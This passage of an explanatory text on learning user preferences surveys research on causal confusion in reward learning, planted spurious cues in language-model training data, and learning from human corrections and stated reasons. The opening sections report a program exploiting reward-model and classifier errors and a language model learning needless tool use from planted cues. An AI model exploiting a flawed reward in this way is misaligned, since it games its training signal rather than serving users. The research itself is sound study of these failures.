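| Airport hotel (nearness 1, gym 1) | 0.96 + 0.06 = 1.02 | 1 |
| Sports resort (nearness 0, gym 20) | 0 + 1.20 = 1.20 | 0 |

The assistant books the resort. It would not have made this mistake when choosing between the usual two hotels, so a reward model that is good enough for a short list may be unsafe for a long search.

To keep the program close to familiar situations, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the situations in the reward model's data from those the program reached, and penalised the program for straying. The penalty did not help at any strength, apparently because the program exploited the classifier's errors too. They also collected comparisons of the program's latest runs and retrained both the reward model and the program, repeating this 50 times. The program still behaved poorly, even though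 the test error stayed very low.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the data to see what worsened the problem. The robots' standard inputs included features that had no effect on the preferences, such as joint angles and the position of the patient's head. Removing them generally improved behaviour, but not in Feeding, where the main error involved a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The reward model always rewarded movement in one direction, but the reward should have become negative once the arm passed the head.

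Even rare wrong labels made the learner behave worse. The researchers simulated a user who sometimes picks the worse run, with probabilities given by the logistic rule, and with this user more data made behaviour worse still. In one case a reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs led to poorer behaviour than one with 98.5 per cent accuracy trained on fewer pairs. This is puzzling because the learner assumes this kind of error and should in principle average it out. One version of the paper attributes the problem to a rising share of wrong labels, but another version shows only a slight rise, from 2.7 per cent of the medium data set to 2.9 per cent of the large one. A possible reason is that the large set has seven times as many pairs but fewer than three times as many runs, so most of the extra pairs compare the same behaviour again.

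Comparing the reward functions in Feeding directly shows why held-out accuracy was a poor guide. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded situations (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the situations the program reached in practice (0.164 against 0.130).

Missing information had a different effect. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, it learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. A program with the same limited view learned to feed the patient properly when trained on the true reward, so the view was enough to do the task but not to infer what the task was. An assistant without Ana's departure times is in a similar position, since it could book the right hotel every time if someone told it which trips required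 the airport.

Learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the labels were perfect and the inputs included every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. Scratching requires the robot to touch the right spot, move along the skin and avoid pressing too hard, all at the same time. The robot's behaviour improved drastically when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether it had scratched. They suspect that the network had learned simple correlations with a few features and so missed a combination in which each feature matters only in some contexts. Explanation E has the same form, because nearness matters to Ana only when she has an early flight.

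Tien and colleagues also weakened their claim about model capacity, meaning the size of the network, as the paper developed. In the 2022 workshop version, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they called reward learning "highly sensitive and non-robust to spurious features and increasing model capacity". The abstract of the full paper keeps the spurious features, adds noise and missing information, and drops capacity. In the appendix, they claim only that a larger network does not necessarily lead to better behaviour. In Feeding, larger networks helped steadily when there was plenty of data. In Reacher they helped at first and then hurt, and with little data they generally hurt, as one would expect from ordinary overfitting. The evidence therefore shows that increasing size alone doesn't solve the problem, but not that larger reward models are more prone to it.

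Chance can also determine which feature the learner follows. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a misleading correlation into a small grid world. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops, and in the recorded runs it usually stops at the goal. A learner may therefore conclude that the aim is to keep the water still, which the agent can do by stopping anywhere. On one task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning earned an average of 8.7 over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the number of repetitions in which the learner learned the spurious goal.

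### Language models with planted patterns

Language models give less uniform results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted nine patterns in training data for three kinds of task. For example, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date, and every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lay between 1 and 5. Each pattern affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning (which teaches a model to reproduce the chosen answer), DPO, and KTO (a related method that learns from answers marked good or bad). In total, they trained 162 models.

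Moving from 10 to 90 per cent often, but not always, lowered accuracy. The fall was large when every chosen answer to a document question was "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy mostly held steady or rose slightly, and DPO and KTO did better than fine-tuning at both levels. When the document questions contained an irrelevant word or date, fine-tuning scored roughly 40 to 48 per cent, against 30 to 34 per cent for DPO and KTO.

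These gaps don't show which method is hardest to mislead. All 162 models had some contaminated training data, so a method may have scored higher because it suits the task. The change between the two levels is better evidence, and Shuieh and colleagues report that fine-tuning's scores fell more sharply on document questions, despite being higher. The fault can also leave accuracy unchanged, because a model that has learned to add a date to a correct answer still gives a correct answer.

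Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, measured reliance on the planted feature directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need code. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue, some from DeepMath, the source of its training problems, and some from GSM8K, a set of school problems it had not trained on. The table shows how often the model searched the web, as a percentage.

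| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Tag reading "reference" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Only the cue differed within each pair of tests, so it must have caused the extra searches. The web label raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent, so a check of final answers would have missed most of its effect. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent.

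The cue's effect depended on how strongly it was correlated with factual questions in training. When 80 per cent of the training questions with the tag instruction were factual, the cue still added 11.7 points to the search rate on DeepMath, but at 70 per cent it added nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold, though they trained each model only once and tested this with a single cue.

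The researchers also argue that a model forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. Their evidence is that the model hardly improved at mathematics during training, and adding programming cues to the mathematics problems caused little needless use of code. But this compares only one tool the model mastered with one it did not. The meaning of the cue seems at least as important, because needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the researchers added the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer.

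To fix this, a second language model judged whether each tool use was necessary, and the trained model lost half a point for every unnecessary one. The effect of the cues then fell to 0.3 points or less, with no loss of accuracy. The reported results with this penalty are for mathematics problems, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well.

### Planted cues and real circumstances

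As in these experiments, held-out records of Ana's work trips can't expose a wrong explanation. Her gym and airport were more tightly linked than most of the planted pairs, so the threshold Yang and colleagues suggest would not protect her if it holds more widely.

A web label is irrelevant to every mathematics problem, so a model should always ignore it. Training that suppresses a suspect feature would therefore succeed in most of these experiments, but it would be a mistake in Ana's case if explanation E is true. The scratching robot is closer to her situation, as are the drivers' histories, which are both useful and misleading.

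The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, or had a formula for it, and could change one feature at will. Tien and colleagues could look up the true reward of a spinning arm, but only Ana can say whether a hotel suited her.

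## Corrections made by acting

Ana can change a booking to show that the hotel doesn't suit her. This is a *correction*, a user's deliberate change to, or statement about, what a system did or inferred. Corrections made by acting, or overrides, also include pushing a robot's arm and rewriting a chatbot's draft.

### What one override adds

Suppose the assistant has settled on gyms as the reason for Ana's airport bookings. Before her next early flight, the central hotel has a gym and the airport hotel doesn't. The assistant books the central hotel, and Ana changes the booking to the airport hotel. The probability of that choice is 0.1 if she likes gyms (G), and 0.9 if she likes being near airports (A) or wants the airport only before an early flight (E). Her 20 work trips left each explanation at 1/3, so Bayes' rule gives

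$$P(G \mid \text{override}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9} \approx 0.05$$

A and E rise to about 0.47 each and remain tied because she had an early flight. One override has nearly eliminated an explanation that her usual trips would never have made less likely, however many she took.

Ana's choice between the two hotels would provide the same evidence if she had made it unprompted. Overrides are valuable because they tend to happen on trips that can distinguish between the explanations. Ana has little reason to intervene when the hotels with gyms are also the ones near the airport. The assistant's mistakes appear on trips where a hotel can have one feature without the other.

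Some overrides teach the assistant much less. The table gives the posteriors after four different changes, starting each time from 1/3.

| Ana's change | Early flight | G | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport hotel with gym to central hotel without | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Central hotel with gym to airport hotel without | yes | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Airport hotel with gym to central hotel without | no | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
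| Central hotel with gym to airport hotel without | no | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The change in the first row is equally surprising under all three explanations, so the assistant should attribute it to chance or to a reason it hasn't considered.

### When the user does nothing

An assistant can also be wrong to treat every booking that Ana leaves alone as approved, because she may not have looked at it. Suppose she checks only half of her bookings, and the assistant again books the central hotel with the gym before an early flight. She overrides it with probability 0.45 under A and 0.05 under G, so an override still favours A by nine to one. She leaves it alone with probability 0.55 under A and 0.95 under G, so leaving it alone favours G by only 1.7 to one, compared with nine to one if she checked every booking.

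People who are watching closely make mistakes too. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and could move it by hand whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded on 75 per cent of trials for half the participants and 25 per cent for the rest. The paper reports that participants left uncorrected 11.3 per cent of the worse robot's failures and 2.8 per cent of the better one's, and needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the worse robot's successes and 9.8 per cent of the better one's. It suggests that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

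Those rates conflict with another result in the same study. If a robot fails three times in four and people miss 11 per cent of its failures, failures should make up about a quarter of the trials they leave alone, but the researchers report 4 per cent. The figures fit together much better if the two robots' labels are swapped, which would reverse the finding. With either labelling, people sometimes overrode good behaviour and failed to correct bad behaviour.

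### Better than the original

An override shows that Ana prefers the new hotel to the old one, but the new one may be far from ideal. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about people who edit a language model's drafts. A user may improve a draft only partly, so a model trained to imitate the edited text may copy its remaining faults. Treating the edit as a preference pair, with the edited text preferred to the original, avoids assuming that the edit is perfect. Such pairs can also help with credit assignment, because a lightly edited email keeps most of the original's properties, whereas two emails that a model wrote separately may differ in many ways.

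Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, apply the same reading to 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. They compared each corrected motion with the motion it replaced, assuming only that the correction was better. They also used the moments before each correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse until the person stepped in. Comparing the two motions point by point was especially good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the earlier moments were better for predicting when someone would intervene. They did not test whether a robot using the learned scores would behave better.

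An earlier study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), found that the timing of a correction helped a model infer a person's goal from the start of the correction, but added little precision once the correction was complete. Timing could also help Ana's assistant identify a circumstance that prompted a correction. If she left a central hotel booked for two weeks, then switched to one at the airport an hour after the airline moved her flight to six in the morning, the flight is a likely reason.

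### Learning from a push

A push on a robot's arm usually changes several features at once. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that carries a cup of coffee too high above a table. Someone pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. A conventional robot yields to the push and then returns to its planned path. Losey and colleagues instead use the push as evidence about what the person wants, so the robot can change the rest of its motion.

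Their robot scores a path $\xi$ by $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ adds up each feature along the path and $\theta$ contains the weights. The push moves the arm at only one point, so the robot bends the rest of its planned path $\xi_r$ smoothly to match. It takes the result, $\xi_h$, to be the path the person intended. The feature difference is

$$\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)$$

Losey and colleagues assume that the person's path has the higher score, and that the weights are probably close to the robot's initial estimate. After some approximations, the most probable weights follow a simple rule:

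$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The weight on a feature rises if the push increased that feature and falls if the push reduced it. The robot then replans its path with the new weights while the task is under way. A given feature difference always changes the weights by the same amount, whereas under the logistic rule the change also depends on how predictable the correction was.

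Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the push raises closeness to the table by 0.5 and tilt by 0.3. The robot adds 0.5 to the weight on closeness, as the person intended, and 0.3 to the weight on tilt. It may now tilt the cup on purpose, and the person has to push again to correct the weight on tilt. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

Ana's override has a side effect too, because her new hotel scores 1 higher on nearness to the airport and 1 lower on gym. If the assistant starts with a weight of 2.2 on the gym and 0 on nearness, the rule changes them to 1.2 and 1. The assistant would still book the central hotel next time, and a second override would make the weights 0.2 and 2. Reducing the gym's weight is right if A or E is true. But if Ana also likes gyms and gave one up to catch her flight, the assistant has unlearned a real preference.

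### One feature at a time

To reduce unintended learning, Losey and colleagues assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would change if it adjusted each weight in turn, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. This takes too long while the arm is moving. They therefore assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, which reduces the method to finding the feature that changed most:

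$$i^* = \arg\max_i |\Delta\Phi_i|$$

The robot updates only that feature's weight. In the coffee example, the weight on closeness increases by 0.5 and the weight on tilt stays the same. The robot chooses which feature to update again at every moment, so a person can still correct several features in turn.

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. On average, this person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and at 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules did equally well when the simulated pushes were perfect.

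Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm with seven joints. In one task, only the weight on distance to the table was wrong, so the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, the weight on the cup's angle was also wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high and at the wrong angle. The researchers chose the goal, showed participants the desired path and told them which rule the robot was using. The results table compares the one-feature rule with updating every weight.

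| Measure | Only table distance wrong | Both features wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with the true ones | no significant difference | better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | better | better |
| Table distance on the final learned path | worse | better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

Participants also felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule, though they spent about as much time and force on their pushes.

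Oddly, a rule built for correcting one feature was worse at correcting the only feature that was wrong. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful with more complex teaching tasks, but this doesn't explain why it did harm in the simpler task. One possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. From those pushes, updating every weight would still have taught the robot something about the table, while the one-feature rule would have changed only the weight on the cup's angle.

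The assumption also fails when someone means to change two features with one push. Like an L2 penalty, the rule's result depends on the features' units, so Losey and colleagues rescaled their features to make them comparable. Ana's override changes nearness and the gym by 1 each, so they tie under the rule. If the database scored nearness from 0 to 2, the rule would pick out nearness only because of the scale.

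Corrections are harder to learn from when they concern something the robot has no feature for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found that such pushes still changed the robot's weights on the features it did have, causing significant unintended learning. Their robot estimates how well its known features explain a push, and learns little from one they explain badly. Without this estimate, an assistant with no data on noise would adjust its weights on gyms and airports if Ana left the central hotel because of a noisy wedding party.

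### Several corrections together

Sometimes a person can't fix everything in one step, and the first step makes something else worse. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms that carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the other and squeezes the bag, and the next push restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets each push separately infers from the first that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

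Li and colleagues judge the whole sequence instead. For each candidate set of weights $\theta$, they calculate

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta^{K-k} R_k(\theta) - \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k^2$$

Here $R_k(\theta)$ is the score of the path after the $k$-th push, $e_k$ is the force of that push, $\delta$ reduces the influence of earlier paths and $\gamma$ is the cost of effort. They then compare $D(\theta)$ with $D^*(\theta)$, the highest value that any sequence of $K$ pushes could have reached under the same weights:

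$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

Comparing with $D^*$ accounts for what the person was able to do. Even the best sequence for someone who cares about the bag includes a brief squeeze, so a brief squeeze is little evidence that the person doesn't care. Finding $D^*$ is slow, but the robot can do it in advance for each candidate.

Nine people corrected the real arms, five times each, and the robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time using the sequence of pushes, 53 per cent using only the final path, and 31 per cent using each push separately, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The final path did less well because the bag was still out of shape along parts of it. In a browser simulation with 15 other participants, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was only one robot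 to correct. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach, and picking one of three candidates is much easier than estimating weights from scratch.

A sequence of actions could also show that Ana likes gyms. Suppose she switches to the airport hotel without a gym, then buys a day pass for a gym in the terminal. The first action alone suggests that she doesn't care about gyms, but the two together suggest that she wanted an airport hotel with a gym and couldn't find one.

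### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

In all these methods, the person changes what the robot does. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that such corrections can leave features confounded. Suppose a laptop and a cup stand side by side on a table, and the user wants the robot to keep away from the laptop. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also takes it away from the cup and from that part of the table. Ngui and colleagues propose that the user leave the robot's motion unchanged and move the laptop until the motion is acceptable.

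Their method learns from *traces*, sequences that lead from a bad situation to an acceptable one. A neural network learns a score for how bad each situation is, which should fall steadily along the trace. In a robot trace the arm moves, and in an environment trace an object moves. They compared four models:

- FERL, an earlier method, takes the robot's state and the positions of the objects as input.
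- The Relational model receives a list of facts about each object, including its type, attributes such as "open" or "fragile", and its position relative to the robot's gripper.
- The Graph model gets objects and their relative positions, and has to work out the important relations itself, including those between objects.
- SoftGraph is a variant of Graph that limits the influence of large or distant objects.

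In the main test, each model was trained with the laptop and cup side by side, and then the laptop was moved elsewhere. The measures were the average squared error of the learned scores, how well the model identified the areas to avoid, and whether it ranked locations in the right order. With robot traces, every model failed, learning to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had first stood. With environment traces, the Relational model learned scores close to the true ones. Graph and SoftGraph marked too wide an area as bad, and FERL failed to connect the problem with the laptop.

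A correction helps to the extent that it breaks the correlation between the possible explanations. When the arm moves away, its distances from the laptop and the cup change together, so either could explain the improvement. Moving only the laptop leaves the arm's distance from the cup unchanged, so that distance can't explain the improvement.

Ngui and colleagues go further and claim that the moved object is the only possible explanation for the edit. But moving the laptop away from the arm's path also moves it away from the cup, and the user might have wanted to protect the laptop from a spill. The Relational model could not have learned that explanation because it considers only the relation between the gripper and each object. It succeeded partly because the true preference was one it could represent. The two graph models can represent relations between objects, but this flexibility may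 have made them less reliable here.

The graph models did better on a preference that resembles explanation E, to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers supplied robot traces with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup, where the score was supposed to stay level. FERL had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same scores for open and closed cups. Graph and SoftGraph came close to zero error for the closed cup. As with Ana's flights, the learner needed a record of whether the circumstance was present, and examples in which it was absent.

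Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so it is not yet known whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop, or would move it in a way that helps. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

Ana can't move a gym from one hotel to another, but she can change her flight and keep her hotel. Suppose the assistant books a central hotel before an early flight, and she keeps the hotel but switches to a flight at noon. The hotel is still as far from the airport, so under A it suits her no better, while under E the later flight removes her objection to it. Her change therefore favours E over A, unless she made it only because she wanted to sleep later.

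## Corrections made in words

Ana's switch from the central hotel with the gym to the airport hotel without one nearly ruled out the explanation that she likes gyms (G). The explanations that she likes airports (A) and that she needs to be near the airport before early flights (E) remained tied, each with a probability of about 0.47. A few words from her could break the tie, but the right change to the assistant's model depends on what she says.

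| What Ana says | Kind of statement | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of the early flight" | Reason | The probability of each explanation for this booking |
| "I do not care about the gym" | Indifference | The weight on the gym, which becomes zero |
| "Only when I fly early" | Scope | The circumstances in which nearness counts |
| "Book the airport hotel whenever I fly early" | Instruction | What the assistant does, whatever the weights |

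A reason is a claim about why she acted, and it may be wrong. Suppose people name the true explanation with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. If Ana names the early flight after her override, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(E \mid \text{override, reason}) = \frac{0.47 \times 0.9}{0.47 \times 0.9 + 0.47 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

A falls to about 0.05 and G to less than 0.01. For a holiday with the usual two hotels, the assistant's estimated probability that she would choose the airport hotel drops from 0.71 to 0.52.

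We still can't tell from her reason what she would do without an early flight. Ana might have a mild general liking for airport hotels, with a weight of 1, plus another 1.2 before early flights. She could then honestly give the flight as her reason and still choose the airport hotel on 73 per cent of holidays. "Only when I fly early" rules out this mixture because it sets the general weight to zero.

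The remark about the gym rules out G but doesn't distinguish A from E. It is a tie expressed in words, because it means that two hotels differing only in their gyms are equally good. The instruction doesn't distinguish between any of the explanations, because it specifies which hotel to book before an early flight but not which to book for the holiday.

### What a speaker leaves out

People who explain a choice usually mention what mattered and leave out the rest. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use these omissions as data. They ask people which of two options they prefer overall, which they prefer on individual features, and which features were important. Assuming that the unmentioned features made no difference, the researchers create new preference pairs by swapping the two options' values on those features while keeping the same winner.

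Suppose Ana says that on an ordinary work trip she chose the airport hotel for its location. The learner invents a pair of hotels that none of her 20 trips offered, with the gym moved to the central hotel, and records that she would still have chosen the airport hotel. In the real pair, the airport hotel scores 1 higher than the central hotel on both nearness and gym. In the invented pair, it scores 1 higher on nearness and 1 lower on gym. Across the two pairs, the gym difference averages zero and no longer correlates with nearness, so the learner gives the gym no weight.

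If Ana mentions two features out of six, the other four allow up to 15 invented pairs. This makes the method efficient but also multiplies any mistake. If she likes gyms too and mentioned only the location because it mattered more, the assistant will unlearn a real preference.

Peng and colleagues considered two ways to interpret an unmentioned feature. If it is irrelevant in general, the learner can give it any possible value in the invented pairs. If it is irrelevant only in this context and for these values, the learner may only swap the values that the two options had. They chose the second interpretation as the more cautious, since someone who ignores the difference between two small gyms may still care about an Olympic pool.

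The first test of the method used simulated users who judged mushrooms with six features and answered every question perfectly. The method needed fewer comparisons than a learner that asked only which mushroom was better, especially when just one feature counted. The second test used real people's descriptions of flight preferences they had been assigned, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 listed which of eight features each description mentioned, and the method again learned faster than a learner that used only comparisons.

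Thirty-six people, in three groups of 12, each judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. The first group only compared the mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third did both and described what mattered. The third group did not report significantly more effort than the first. The second group found the work harder than the first did, even though it had less to do than the third. Groups of 12 are too small to show that writing descriptions adds no effort. The researchers also assigned the participants their preferences, so the study shows that people can pass on a reason they have been given, but it doesn't test whether they know their own reasons.

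### A reason as a direction

Peng and colleagues need a list of named features. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose a method called ReCouPLe that does without one. A language model, which they leave unchanged, turns the description of a robot's task into a list of numbers $\theta$ and the user's reason into a list $\psi$. A second network turns the robot's motion $\tau$ into a list $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length, and this network is the only part that learns. All three lists are then directions in one space, and the score of a motion is

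$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$$

ReCouPLe splits each motion into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The score splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$. For example, in a two-dimensional space with a task of (1, 1) and a reason of (1, 0), a preferred motion of (1, 1) scores 2 and a rejected motion of (0, 0) scores 0. The reason accounts for one point of this two-point gap, and the remainder accounts for the other.

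Training then tries to move the whole gap into the first part. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{reason} + \lambda_1 L_{rest} + \lambda_2 L_{ratio}$$

- $L_{reason}$ is the usual logistic loss, computed from $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the preferred motion has to win on the stated reason.
- $L_{rest}$ limits what the remainder can explain. In the strict version, ReCouPLe-EC, it is the squared gap in $r_{\perp}$, which is 1 in the example. The looser ReCouPLe-IC asks only that the gap in $r_{\parallel}$ be larger than the gap in $r_{\perp}$, and adds the ordinary loss on the total score.
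- $L_{ratio}$ applies when $r_{\parallel}$ exceeds a set share of the score's total size, and stops the network from squeezing everything into the direction of the reason.

The main experiment used a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, so colour identified it perfectly. The reason given with each comparison was that the cube was larger. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours, which reversed the correlation.

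They compared ReCouPLe with three alternatives: a separate reward model for each task, a shared model for all tasks, and a shared model with an extra loss for the reason but no split, which they adapted from Peng and colleagues' method. The robot received either a camera image or a list of measurements, including each cube's size and colour. Nearly all the models did well while the colours stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of comparisons they predicted correctly after the swap, averaged over the tasks in each experiment.

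| Model | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no reasons | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Shared model, no reasons | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Shared model, reasons without the split | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

A score well below 50 means the model was choosing by colour. The strict version came first or tied for first in every column, though with measurements and four tasks it beat the shared model by only 1.4 points.

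Stating the reason was not enough on its own; the remainder also had to be prevented from explaining the choice. When Hwang and colleagues removed $L_{rest}$, accuracy with measurements fell to 72.6 per cent with two tasks and 74.5 per cent with four. The four-task figure was lower than the shared model's accuracy without any reasons.

It also came from having more than one task. The language model has no access to the cubes, so within a single task the network could record redness along the direction for "larger" and still fit every comparison. This fails when a second task has the same reason but the larger cube is blue. Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on at least two tasks in every test. The additional tasks help in the same way as Ana's second city, where the gym was in the other hotel. If an assistant learned its own representation of hotels from only her original 20 trips, it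 could still take "it's near the airport" to mean that the hotel has a gym. An assistant with labelled columns for gyms and distance would not have this problem.

The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, did better than the strict one, ReCouPLe-EC, when people could have several reasons for a preference. In another simulation, the robot moved a puck across a floor whose colour indicated the better motion, and each task had four or five possible reasons. After the colours were reversed, the shared model without reasons scored 36.7 and 22.7 per cent on the two tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 71.3 and 76.0, and ReCouPLe-IC scored 79.3 and 90.0. The strict version assumes that two options are equal apart from the stated reason, but two hotels usually differ in other ways too.

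Users would not have to explain every choice. The strict version scored 78.3 per cent on picking up the larger cube when it had reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and 82.0 per cent when it had reasons for all of them. A separate model that used no reasons scored 54.0 per cent. On an unfamiliar task, both versions predicted preferences better than the alternatives, scoring 66.3 and 62.7 per cent against about 55.

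A program that knew the true reward generated all of these reasons, and it never gave colour as the reason for the preference. ReCouPLe would rely on a mistaken reason just as much. It also assumes that the reason distinguishes the two options. Ana's early flight distinguishes them only when combined with nearness, so the network's input would have to include the departure time.

### Whether people know their reasons

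Many psychologists would object that people often don't know why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may explain their actions by judging which causes are plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they decided. Their explanations are then right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Some of their evidence concerned people who could not report that their attitudes had changed. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the essay's position, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. In a 1969 experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues, people agreed to a second round of electric shocks after hearing either a good justification or a poor one. Those given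 the poor one reacted less to the shocks and learned faster, apparently because they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were mild, but they did not report significantly less pain.

Experiments on *choice blindness* are closer than these studies to asking Ana about a hotel, because they ask people to explain a choice they have just made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first one. People saw pairs of women's faces and picked the more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of 15 trials used a card trick to give them the rejected face instead. People missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

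Their explanations showed no sign of being invented. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion, and found no significant difference. Choice blindness also occurs outside the laboratory. In a supermarket experiment described in *Magic on the Menu*, shoppers tasted two jams from double-ended jars that the experimenters secretly turned over before the second tasting. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs in people's pupils and behaviour that some may notice more than they admit.

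The experiments show that a fluent explanation doesn't prove the reason is real. They don't show that people misreport their reasons for choices they did make, because people had no real reasons to report for the swapped choices. They also suggest a risk for an assistant with a faulty record. If it wrongly tells Ana that she chose the central hotel last time and asks why, she may give a reason anyway. She may also come to like the hotel more. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can show a stronger preference for the rejected option after a swap.

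### When a stated reason is good evidence

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. More recent work suggests that these conditions hold in many ordinary choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size and traffic for a home. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices.

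The correlations calculated for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants reported less reliably how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used a mental shortcut.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and infer the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants. Ana's assistant is in the observers' position, so she can probably tell it something it could not work out from her bookings.

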